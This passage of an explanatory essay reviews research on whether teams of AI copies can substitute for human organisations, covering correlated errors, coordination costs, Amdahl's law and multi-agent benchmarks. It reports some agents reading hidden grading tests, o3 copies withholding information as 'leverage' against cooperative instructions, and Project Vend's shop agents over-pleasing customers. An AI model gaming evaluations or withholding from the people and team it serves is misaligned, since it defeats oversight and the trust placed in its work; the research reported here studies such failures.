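| Repeated answers from Llama 3 models (Bay and Yearick) | 0.41–0.61 | 1.6–2.4 |
| Repeated answers from the best model in one test (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Six different models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 2.4 |

A model's repeated answers can be almost identical. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual citizens would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters, and Llama for 84 to 90 per cent. Five runs were no more accurate than one for the worst-served groups.

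Different models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

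In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes counted for about 2.2 independent ones, and their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Across three such tests, Kohli estimates that ten people would count for 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and the "right" answer was whatever most of a hundred people had chosen, which gives people some advantage.

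Even so, a team with fewer independent votes can win. If five people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time, so a single copy that is right 70 per cent of the time beats them. Correlated errors limit how much further copies can improve on the first. A superhuman system may therefore beat a small panel easily but still lose to a large one whose members make different mistakes.

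Average correlation can understate how often models fail together. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger test failed on the same 5.2 per cent of competition mathematics problems, while a standard calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1 per cent. The higher figure is imprecise because it is based on only 17 problems, but no method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved any of them.

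### Would a more varied group find what copies miss?

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that breakthroughs come from groups whose members think differently, and give three reasons. The first is that varied groups search more widely. They cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which says that a varied group can be expected to outperform a group of the best individuals on a sufficiently hard problem, because where one person's method gets stuck, another's can continue. For example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images revealed constraints on the shape of DNA that James Watson and Francis Crick used to build a full model.

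**Varied groups are also slower to give up on unpopular ideas.** For decades most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct. A group can also have some members who are cautious while others take risks. Most engineers of the Wright brothers' time could accept the evidence that powered flight was hopeless, as long as somebody else tried it anyway.

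The outsiders turned out to be right in these cases, and people remember fewer of the cases where outsiders were wrong. Hong and Page's theorem also doesn't establish how many methods one superhuman copy might have. Still, the risk to the substitution argument is real, because replacing each member of a laboratory with a better researcher could make the laboratory worse if all the replacements pursue the same idea.

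How serious this is depends on whether the neglected idea is rare among the copies or absent. If one copy in 10,000 would pursue the bacterial explanation, about ten copies in a team of 100,000 would do so. They would lose any vote, but an experiment could prove them right. If training has led every copy to dismiss the idea, adding more copies won't help.

Defenders of copying reply that the model is unlikely to lack the idea. One person learns from a tiny part of what people have written, whereas a model learns from the writing of an enormous number of people with different methods and opinions. A coordinator can tell one copy to reason as a microbiologist and another as a sceptical statistician. Their reasoning can then diverge further as they work on different material.

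Singer and Garzino Demo answer that a model prompted to criticise itself still has the same gaps. If its training data lacked some chemical interaction, all its imagined critics will generally overlook it too. They also accept that copies told to reason like an economist and a political theorist can bring some of the benefits of a varied group. So prompting can change the approach a copy takes, but it can't supply a fact that none of the copies has learned.

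Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested whether varied prompts help on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Eight copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, attempted each problem and voted. In the varied teams, some copies were told to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem first. Three mixtures of these prompts scored 40, 40 and 38. Teams with identical prompts averaged 39.3 over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so the variety made no measurable difference. Teams that used only one of the special strategies scored 36 to 39, which suggests that these instructions were weaker and that any benefit from variety had to make up for this.

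However, Nitarach measured only the vote. A mixture of strategies might find more right answers that are then outvoted by wrong ones. The vote left room for improvement, since twenty attempts with the same model included a right answer to about 45.5 of the problems, and a hundred attempts to about 49, while the best vote scored 42. Bay and Yearick cite earlier work in which varied prompts helped when a scoring model picked the best answer. The reply may therefore be stronger where the team has a checker.

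Other evidence is less encouraging. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the options and made the models' answers more random, and the nine judges still counted for about 2.2 votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered that to 1.9. But each change was the same for all nine judges, and none had a distinct role. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that changing the prompt or the randomness did not stop one model's outputs from being too similar, and that different models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. None of these experiments tested whether copies with different roles would pursue different scientific hypotheses for months.

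A developer can also mix in different models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for variety gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten tests, by up to 4.3 per hundred questions. In Chen's experiment, three models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal ability, the majority answer scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on hard questions. The developer of a system far ahead of every other model would have to accept weaker members to get a more varied group.

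## What coordination costs as teams grow

When several copies share one job, they have to tell each other what they found and decide who does what next. Coordination cost is the performance, time or computation the team loses by doing this, compared with one copy doing everything. The substitution argument works only if this loss stays small enough.

### Where the losses come from

Members of a team pass on only part of what is in their context windows. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) gave teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 an eight-step calculation, with one agent responsible for each step. All ten runs failed over whether to round at every step or only at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never agreed, because the rule concerned the boundary between steps and no agent was responsible for it. A single copy might have picked the wrong rule, but it would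 probably have used the same one throughout.

Teams also duplicate work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents making a diorite wall in a planning test based on Minecraft. An agent working alone looked up the recipe, put the stone on the crafting grid and made the wall. A team with a coordinator split the task among three helpers, but only the third did necessary work. The first researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and the second checked the inventory, which everyone could already see.

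Spare members can add to a team's coordination burden. Some of Destefanis and Aste's teams had eight agents for a specification with only four parts. The four agents without a part sent 62 per cent of all messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

The remaining problems are delays and the spread of errors. A helper can't start until it has the results it depends on, and a coordinator can't finish until the slowest helper reports back. A copy that receives a wrong figure from another copy may have no reason to check it, so the mistake can spread through later work, much as it did in the chain of shuffles.

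### Who talks to whom

If everyone in a team of *n* can talk to everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Eight members make 28 pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500. If the other members talk only to one coordinator, a team of 1,000 needs 999 links. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, used the growth in pairs to help explain Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers also take up the time of the people who train them.

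A team with a single coordinator needs fewer communication links, but the coordinator has much more to read. If each of 999 helpers sends a 300-word report, the coordinator receives about 300,000 words, the length of several novels. Middle managers can reduce this load. With ten subordinates each, 111 coordinators in three layers can direct 1,000 workers, and none of them reads more than ten reports at a time. But a worker's report then goes through two more rounds of summarising before it reaches the top. If each round keeps a crucial detail nine times out of ten, the detail reaches the top about 81 per cent of the time.

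The number of possible pairs in a team is an upper limit on how many pairs talk. Destefanis and Aste recorded every message in 1,902 runs with up to 16 agents. The number of messages at first grew almost as fast as the square of team size, but much of this growth came from an early round of introductions. In the largest teams, the number of messages levelled off as agents began to address everyone at once. Nearly all the agents talked to each other when they had to piece together a shared specification, but few did when each was responsible for a few steps in a chain.

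Shared files can replace many private messages, because one agent writes a file once and the others can all read it. In the task with a shared specification, requiring agents to use files cut the output of eight-agent teams by about 42 per cent. In the task with a chain of steps, where files already carried most of the information, the same rule added work. Naming one agent as coordinator did not make it the centre of communication or reliably improve success, though that may depend on how well the model coordinates. Some agents had found and read the hidden grading tests, but the results for files and coordinators held up when the researchers repeated the key comparisons with the tests out of reach.

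Brooks's remedy was the "surgical team", in which one lead programmer does the critical work and specialists support them. Wu, Liang and Hu tested a version for AI agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026). Their lead is a coordinator that assigns parts to specialists and combines the results, so it is more of a manager than Brooks's surgeon was.

In the first experiment, ordinary teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications with the model Kimi K2 Turbo. Token use per agent fell as teams grew, reached its lowest point at around eight agents, and then rose. This doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because total token use kept rising throughout, a low average may simply mean that each agent did less, and the measure ignores the quality of the applications.

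The second experiment did measure quality, using an older model, moonshot-v1-8k, to build five applications. The surgical team completed 84 per cent of the required functions on average, against 51 per cent for MetaGPT, an established framework that gives agents fixed roles in a software company. But the surgical team also used about four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long, so structure wasn't the only difference between them.

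The comparison with Claude Code, a coding agent, is closer. The surgical team completed 85.7 per cent of the functions and Claude Code 82.0 per cent. The team used almost the same number of tokens but took a third longer. A lead of under four points on five applications is weak evidence that the structure helps. Wu and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the surgical team, so they haven't tested whether fewer links make large teams work better.

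### Work that has to wait

No structure removes the need to do some steps in order. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how strongly this limits what extra processors can do. If a fraction *p* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* equally fast workers finish it

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast as one worker, even if communication costs nothing. When 5 per cent of the work must happen in order, *p* is 0.95. Ten workers are then 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred are 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand are 19.6 times as fast. No team can be more than 20 times as fast, because the ordered part alone takes a twentieth of the original time.

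In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each job had twenty programming subtasks, which the researchers assigned in advance to keep coordination simple. For a team of five, the law limits the speed-up to 3.6 times on the most parallel jobs they tested, 1.7 times on mixed jobs and 1.2 times on mostly sequential ones.

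The measured speed-ups came in the same order, and the sequential jobs gained almost nothing. Even on the most parallel jobs, the typical speed-up across team sizes was about 2.2, significantly below the limit. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash teams accounted for most of the shortfall, while the Claude teams did not fall significantly below the limit. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own subtasks, the teams also had conflicting changes, extra communication and slow members who delayed the rest.

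Amdahl's law applies equally to people and AI copies. It limits how much a team adds to one fast copy, but fast copies are still faster than people at thinking that must be done in sequence. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait in experiments, since a cell culture that needs five days to grow takes five days for people and copies alike.

Amdahl's law also assumes a job of fixed size, whereas larger organisations often take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares it with Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpart that covers growing workloads. If the part that must be done in order takes 5 per cent of a team's time however much work the team takes on, a thousand workers get through about 950 times as much as one. This helps a team of copies processing insurance claims, which are largely independent, but it doesn't help much with finding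 a single proof.

### One agent against a team on the same budget

Coordination may make a team's answers worse as well as slower. Kim and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison of teams with single agents. The 2026 version covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one way of organising the agents and one set of tasks. All the agents had the same tools, and each team had the same total computation as a single agent.

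The nine models were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. All are now outdated. Besides a single agent, the researchers tested four kinds of team:

- three copies that worked separately, with their outputs simply joined together and no vote;
- a coordinator with three helpers;
- three copies that discussed the task over three rounds;
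- a hybrid with both a coordinator and some discussion.

The table gives one agent's average score and, for two of the team structures, the change relative to that score.

| Tasks | One agent (%) | Separate copies | Coordinator and helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
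| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. A single agent has to do these one after another. Sequential planning can't be divided this way, and every kind of team did worse on it than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Discussion worked best on web research and office work, with gains of 9.2 and 5.6 per cent. Averaged over all the tasks and team structures, using a team changed performance by −0.3 per cent, so the type of task mattered far more than whether there was a team.

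A trial used only 4,800 tokens on average, or 1,200 per agent if a coordinator and three helpers shared them equally. A single agent took about 7 turns, a coordinated team 28 and a hybrid team 44. The teams therefore had to use much of a small token budget on messages, which is a severe handicap when each step requires keeping track of the last.

#### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent scores above about 45 per cent. This figure comes from a statistical model fitted to all 260 results. In that model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

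0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is one agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect turns negative at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 per cent. A better single agent leaves less room for improvement, but the team still has to pay the cost of coordination.

Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. The term behind it is no longer significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. The only term that passes both of their stricter statistical checks is for a different pattern, in which tasks that one agent does well on also tend to suit teams. With only six sets of tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of one agent's high score from the effect of sequential work. The threshold matched 15 of 16 cases on the software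 and command-line tasks, but discussion between agents improved office work even though one agent already scored 62.9 per cent.

The full statistical model also accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures together add about one percentage point. Using a different measure of the AI model's ability raises the full version's R² to 0.413.

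On the original tasks, the predictive model picked the best structure for 87 per cent of the configurations held back for testing. For web research with three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid would be best. The best teams raised GPT-5.2's score from 45 to 48 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34 to 48.

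#### How much errors multiply

Kim and colleagues put "error amplification" at 17.2 for copies working separately and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, compared with 1 for a single agent. They attribute the lower figure for coordinated teams to the coordinator being able to catch mistakes before combining the results.

The 17-fold figure estimates, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work their failures to coordinate caused, not how many more answers they got wrong. One agent scored 46.6 per cent and separate copies scored 37.0 per cent, so their failure rates were 53.4 and 63.0 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Amplification also had no significant effect of its own on performance once the analysis included the other measures of coordination. On most tasks, copies with a coordinator failed less often than separate copies, but the difference was far smaller than a factor of four.

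### When every member holds part of the data

The budgets in that study may exaggerate the cost of coordination. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, measured it differently. They divided the data for 30 algorithmic problems among 2 to 100 copies of a model, which had to exchange messages or files to find the answer. The total amount of data grew with the team, so each copy always held about the same amount. For comparison, a single copy received all the data at once. The relative coordination cost for a team of *k* is

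1 − (success rate of *k* copies) / (success rate of one copy with all the data)

On the easiest problems, two copies succeeded 82.0 per cent of the time and one copy with all the data 96.7 per cent, so the cost was 1 − 82.0/96.7, or 15.2 per cent. The costs for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were:

| Copies | Combining results, such as finding a maximum | Passing results to neighbours, such as running totals | Rearranging everything, such as sorting |
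|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.2% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 30.3% | 32.9% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 33.1% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 24.2% | 61.8% | 83.8% |
| 50 | 45.9% | 80.0% | 100% |

A coordination cost of 100 per cent means that the team never succeeded. The single copy also often failed on the larger problems, sorting correctly only 26.7 per cent of the time when given the data of 50 copies. But dividing the data did not make success more likely at any team size up to 100 copies.

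The copies often communicated sensibly. To find a maximum, for example, they sent their results to one member without being told to. Many then failed to turn those results into a correct answer. In one run, a copy submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of 100 members. In another, 100 copies gave 12 different answers to the same problem. Other copies collected all the data but made simple arithmetic mistakes. On the hardest problems, teams did worse when a leader emerged, because that copy received more data than it could handle.

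Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B. All three are open models from 2025 and are no longer near the frontier. The scoring was strict because every copy had to submit the complete answer, while a company needs only one correct final report. The comparison also favours the single copy, which never has to find out what the others know. A group of people who each had part of the data would also do worse than one person who could take in all of it.

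### Adding members to one discussion

Some losses remain even when every copy can read everything. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), one to eight copies of a model discussed a question for three rounds. They spoke in turn, each copy read the whole conversation so far, and the first one wrote the final answer. The models were small (7 or 8 billion weights) and large (70 or 72 billion) versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which date from 2024 and are badly outdated.

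Teams of the small models got steadily worse as they grew. With the large models, Li and colleagues report that accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. Larger teams have longer conversations, which are harder for a model to read and might have explained the fall, so the researchers added neutral filler to keep the length the same for every team size. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy still rose from 60.8 per cent with two copies to 72.6 per cent with four, then fell to 64.7 per cent with eight.

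These percentages come from 17 questions asked three times, or 51 answers, so the rise is six more correct answers and the fall is four fewer. Other results don't fit the curve well. When the copies of Llama took turns in a different way, their philosophy scores simply fell, from 94.1 per cent with two copies to 86.7 per cent with eight. The evidence that too much discussion can hurt is stronger than the evidence for a particular peak. On abstract algebra, Llama-3.1-70B lost 27 percentage points between one copy and eight, or 14 of the 51 answers.

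A conversation about Aristotle's concept of incontinence (acting against one's own better judgment) showed one cause. With four or five copies, the discussion filled with apologies, thanks and praise, and some copies confused the concept with a related one. With eight, enough copies repeated the correct answer to outweigh the confusion. The score recovered because the model already tended to know the answer, and the discussion had added little.

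### What an equal budget can't answer

Giving a team and a single copy equal computation shows which uses it better. If the team does ten times as much work, the extra work alone may explain why it beats the single copy. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, Stanford researchers found that the apparent advantage of teams came largely from extra computation, though with important exceptions.

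The substitution argument can hold even if teams are inefficient. A hundred engineers cost more than one, but a company hires them because one engineer couldn't finish the job in time. A team of copies may waste half its computation and still do something a single copy can't, because the material doesn't fit in one context window, the deadline is too short, or a copy working alone stops making progress however long it runs. To test this, researchers could give one copy more computation until its score stopped improving, then see whether a team could score higher. They would also need jobs large enough to use the extra members, and a three-step crafting task is too small.

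A more recent experiment comes somewhat closer. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol as the coordinator and gave it between 2 and 16 helpers running a cheaper model, Luna. When the helpers worked on planning, two of them improved the score by 3.2 per cent over a single agent, and sixteen improved it by 7.1 per cent, so eight times as many helpers slightly more than doubled the gain. However, the team members were not all copies of one model, and the single agent had a smaller budget than the team.

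Equal-budget tests are rare for the largest teams. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that nobody attempted a single-agent run when OpenAI put about ten thousand agents at a time on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The team solved the problem despite its coordination costs, but without a single-agent run for comparison, we can't tell whether one agent with far more time would also have solved it.

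## Whether a strong model is also a strong coordinator

Some of the teams' losses, such as the wasted work in the Minecraft test, came from bad coordination. The fourth premise of the substitution argument implies that a superhuman system would coordinate better than the person it replaces, just as it does other tasks better. But the best engineer in a firm is often not its best manager, and the strongest model may likewise not be the best coordinator.

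### What a coordinator does

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a coordinator in a product from 2025. A user asks a question, and a lead agent directs several helpers that search for the answer. One of Anthropic's examples asks for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A coordinator has to do six things with a question like this:

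1. Split the job, for example by giving each helper a few of the companies.
2. Assign the parts. Each helper needs a goal, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and a clear limit to its part.
3. Keep track of the work. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan at the start, because the software cuts off its context at 200,000 tokens and the plan might otherwise disappear.
4. Judge conflicting reports. If one source lists ten directors and another lists eleven, the coordinator has to work out whether somebody has just resigned.
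5. Revise the plan, perhaps by sending new helpers to fill the gaps.
6. Stop when further searching would add too little.

Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent were bad at several parts of coordination. Some launched 50 helpers for a simple question, or kept searching for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent told its helpers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers responded by doing part of the coordinating in advance. They wrote rules into the lead agent's instructions that called for one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four helpers for a comparison, and perhaps more than ten for complex research.

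With these rules, a team in which Claude Opus 4 directed helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. It is unclear how much of that gain came from good coordination rather than from using more tokens. Anthropic's teams typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and its single agents about four times as many, so a team reads and writes nearly four times as much as one agent. On a public test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores. Anthropic also wrote that models were not yet very good at delegating to one another in real time. Its lead agent had to wait for a whole batch of helpers to finish and could not redirect one that had gone wrong.

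### Why a strong model might be good at it

Coordinating is mostly reading and writing. A coordinator has to explain what it wants, predict how the reader will understand it, and notice when a reply misses the point. Language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing, including project plans and arguments between colleagues, and are good at all three. Ngo expects copies to eventually work together better than people for the same reason.

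A copy also starts out with the same abilities as its helpers, so it can try an instruction on one of them before sending it to a thousand. A human manager can't test a memo on a duplicate of the recipient. Anthropic similarly had an agent try a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time. So a model can improve the instructions that other agents receive, at least when it can test them.

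A coordinator with the same weights as its helpers has the same abilities they do, but it may not know what those abilities are. It may assign the helpers work that they will do badly and then fail to see what is wrong with the result, just as a person who can't sing in tune may be unable to hear that they are off-key.

### Tasks that last a month

Tests of AI systems mostly measure performance on short tasks, but managing a project takes as long as the project itself. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* classifies diagnosing a patient as a one-hour task, negotiating a business deal as a one-day task, and supervising a large project as a one-month task. A system could therefore outperform every member of a laboratory at their hour-long and day-long tasks and still be unable to run the laboratory.

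Ngo gives several reasons to expect this. He thinks staying coherent over long periods is very hard, even for people. The longer a model works, the less its situation resembles anything in its training. Long tasks also take more computation and time to train on, so developers can collect fewer examples of them.

In 2023, he thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing effective plans with many steps, but that the best humans would still be better at pursuing a plan over several days. He added that a written plan doesn't get anyone very far, because the best plans often amount to trying something, seeing what happens and trying again. A coordinator spends most of its time carrying out and adjusting plans in this way.

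AI systems have since become able to work for much longer, so this gap may close without special effort. The gap matters mainly for how people interpret test results, because beating experts at day-long tasks is weak evidence that a model can manage a thousand copies for a year.

### When one copy manages another

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a copy of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because Claudius gave customers so many discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs switched to newer versions of Claude, supplied better tools and gave Claudius a manager, a chief executive called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval.

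After Seymour Cash arrived as chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. But it refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of a sale. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic suspects this may have happened despite Seymour Cash.

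One customer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A lawyer might have missed that too, but a manager who knows exactly what the employee knows, and is just as eager to please, adds little protection against the employee's mistakes. Anthropic says the two agents had so many of the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. On some nights they also spent hours exchanging increasingly ecstatic congratulations.

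This evidence comes from one shop, where Anthropic changed several things at once and customers enjoyed tricking the models running it. Those models were from the Claude 4 family, which newer ones have replaced, and better instructions later fixed some of the problems, including the nightly conversations. The experiment shows that a second copy of a model can be made manager without adding independent judgment, but it can't show how well a superhuman copy would manage.

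Managing copies also requires different knowledge from managing people. Over months, a human manager learns which employees are careful and which exaggerate, and reads their reports accordingly. Copies of one model start out equally careful and tend to exaggerate in the same way, so comparing them reveals less. A manager of people also spends much effort on motivation, which copies may not need. Seymour Cash nevertheless sent Claudius rousing messages about building an empire. Models have learned about management almost entirely from writing about people, and some of it may not apply to copies.

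### Coordination without a manager

The changes that helped the shop most were more mundane than adding a chief executive. Claudius had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, which made prices higher and promised waits longer, but realistic. Anthropic describes this change as rediscovering the value of bureaucracy. A third agent, which took over custom clothing and other branded goods, also helped, probably because its job was clearly separate from selling snacks.

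Much human coordination happens without a manager. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of firms use less of it, though nobody told them to and most don't know why the price rose. Scientists publish their methods because their field expects it, and a company can trust a supplier it has never met because courts enforce contracts. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo points out that such structures and norms help solve problems. The rules of a debate, for example, can make it easier or harder to find out who is right.

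If copies replace the members of a firm one at a time, they inherit the firm's procedures and the market around it. This helps the substitution argument, but the procedures were designed for people. A rule that two employees must sign every large payment protects against one careless or dishonest person, but it protects much less if both signatures come from copies that make the same mistakes. A very large team of copies would also need some procedures that no human firm has had. Designing those is a different skill from managing a project, and tests on individual tasks would not measure it.

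### Does teamwork improve with general ability?

If strong models are also good at coordination, stronger models should work together better. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a setting that made cooperation very easy. They divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task required four particular pieces. A public list showed which copy held each piece. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept it too. The researchers instructed every copy to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

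The best strategy is for each copy to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task when it is complete. A copy can ask in one round and submit in the next, so ten copies with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds (10 copies × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A simple program that followed this strategy averaged 204 tasks.

To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program made all the requests, so the copies only had to send information and submit their tasks. In the other, a program answered every request, so the copies only had to request information and submit their tasks. The researchers also ran the original game with twenty copies. The table shows how many tasks each team finished, as a percentage of what the simple program achieved with the same number of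 players.

| Model | Ten copies | Ten copies, program asks | Ten copies, program sends | Twenty copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 50.9 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 27.1 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 18.3 |
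| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 6.7 |

OpenAI's o3 was a stronger model than o3-mini, but its copies finished a third as many tasks. They understood the game well enough, since they reached 95 per cent when a program sent the information for them. They did worse on their own because they held information back. Yadav and colleagues found language about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39 per cent of o3's private notes. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for. The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language.

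The explanation fits o3-mini less well, although Yadav and colleagues put it in the same group. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests and almost never mentioned withholding in its notes. Its score collapsed only when a program requested every missing piece in every round. Perhaps its copies couldn't keep up with so many messages.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. The correlation between the models' general ratings and their scores was only 0.16. With eight models, however, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship could still exist. The comparison of o3 with o3-mini does show that a developer can't assume a more capable model will cooperate better.

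The failures were also easy to reduce. When the instructions spelled out the three steps of the best strategy, GPT-5-mini finished twice as many tasks and o3 finished 83 per cent more. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent raised o3 from 34 tasks to 100. Hiding how much the other copies had earned helped most models but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15 per cent. Even after its improvement, o3 finished less than half of the possible total.

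#### From ten copies to twenty

The last column of the table bears on whether skill in a small team carries over to a large one. Doubling the number of copies from ten to twenty raised the maximum number of tasks a team could finish from 204 to 400. Most teams finished more tasks but a smaller share of the total. Claude Sonnet 4's share fell from 65 to 51 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing from the extra copies, finishing 82 tasks, down from 84 in the ten-copy run used for this comparison, though its results varied a lot between runs.

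Yadav and colleagues report a much steeper decline in what they call pipeline efficiency, the share of tasks a copy submits once it has everything it needs, but their comparison greatly exaggerates the decline. They give a fall from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, for all eight models, their figure for twenty copies equals the number of finished tasks divided by 400, which is a different quantity. The real losses vary between models, and o3 improved slightly.

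Twenty is still a very small team. The coordinator of a larger team faces problems that a coordinator of ten never does, such as choosing middle managers and deciding which of their reports to trust. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team was far larger, but its success doesn't show how much effort better coordination would have saved.

#### Ten coordinators with the same helpers

None of Yadav and colleagues' copies was in charge of the others. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model coordinates others. Each of ten models directed helpers from the same pool of smaller models on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to writing long surveys. The coordinator could not use tools or solve the task alone, and Gao and colleagues hid part of the material from it. It had to split the work, choose a helper for each part and combine the results.

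With the same helpers available, GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5 and the weakest coordinator averaged 25.2. Bigger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by ten points, and a large Qwen model beat a small one by fifteen. These results are the best evidence here that coordination improves with general ability. There were exceptions, such as in mathematics, where the small Qwen scored 69 as a coordinator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60. A strong coordinator may also have put some of its own reasoning into the instructions it wrote, which would raise its score without any skill at managing.

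Gao and colleagues also had a model grade how the coordinators worked. The coordinators scored higher on splitting and assigning tasks than on combining the results, which was their weakest step. Using more helpers at once did not reliably save more time. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number running in parallel, because its helpers spent less time waiting or repeating each other's work.

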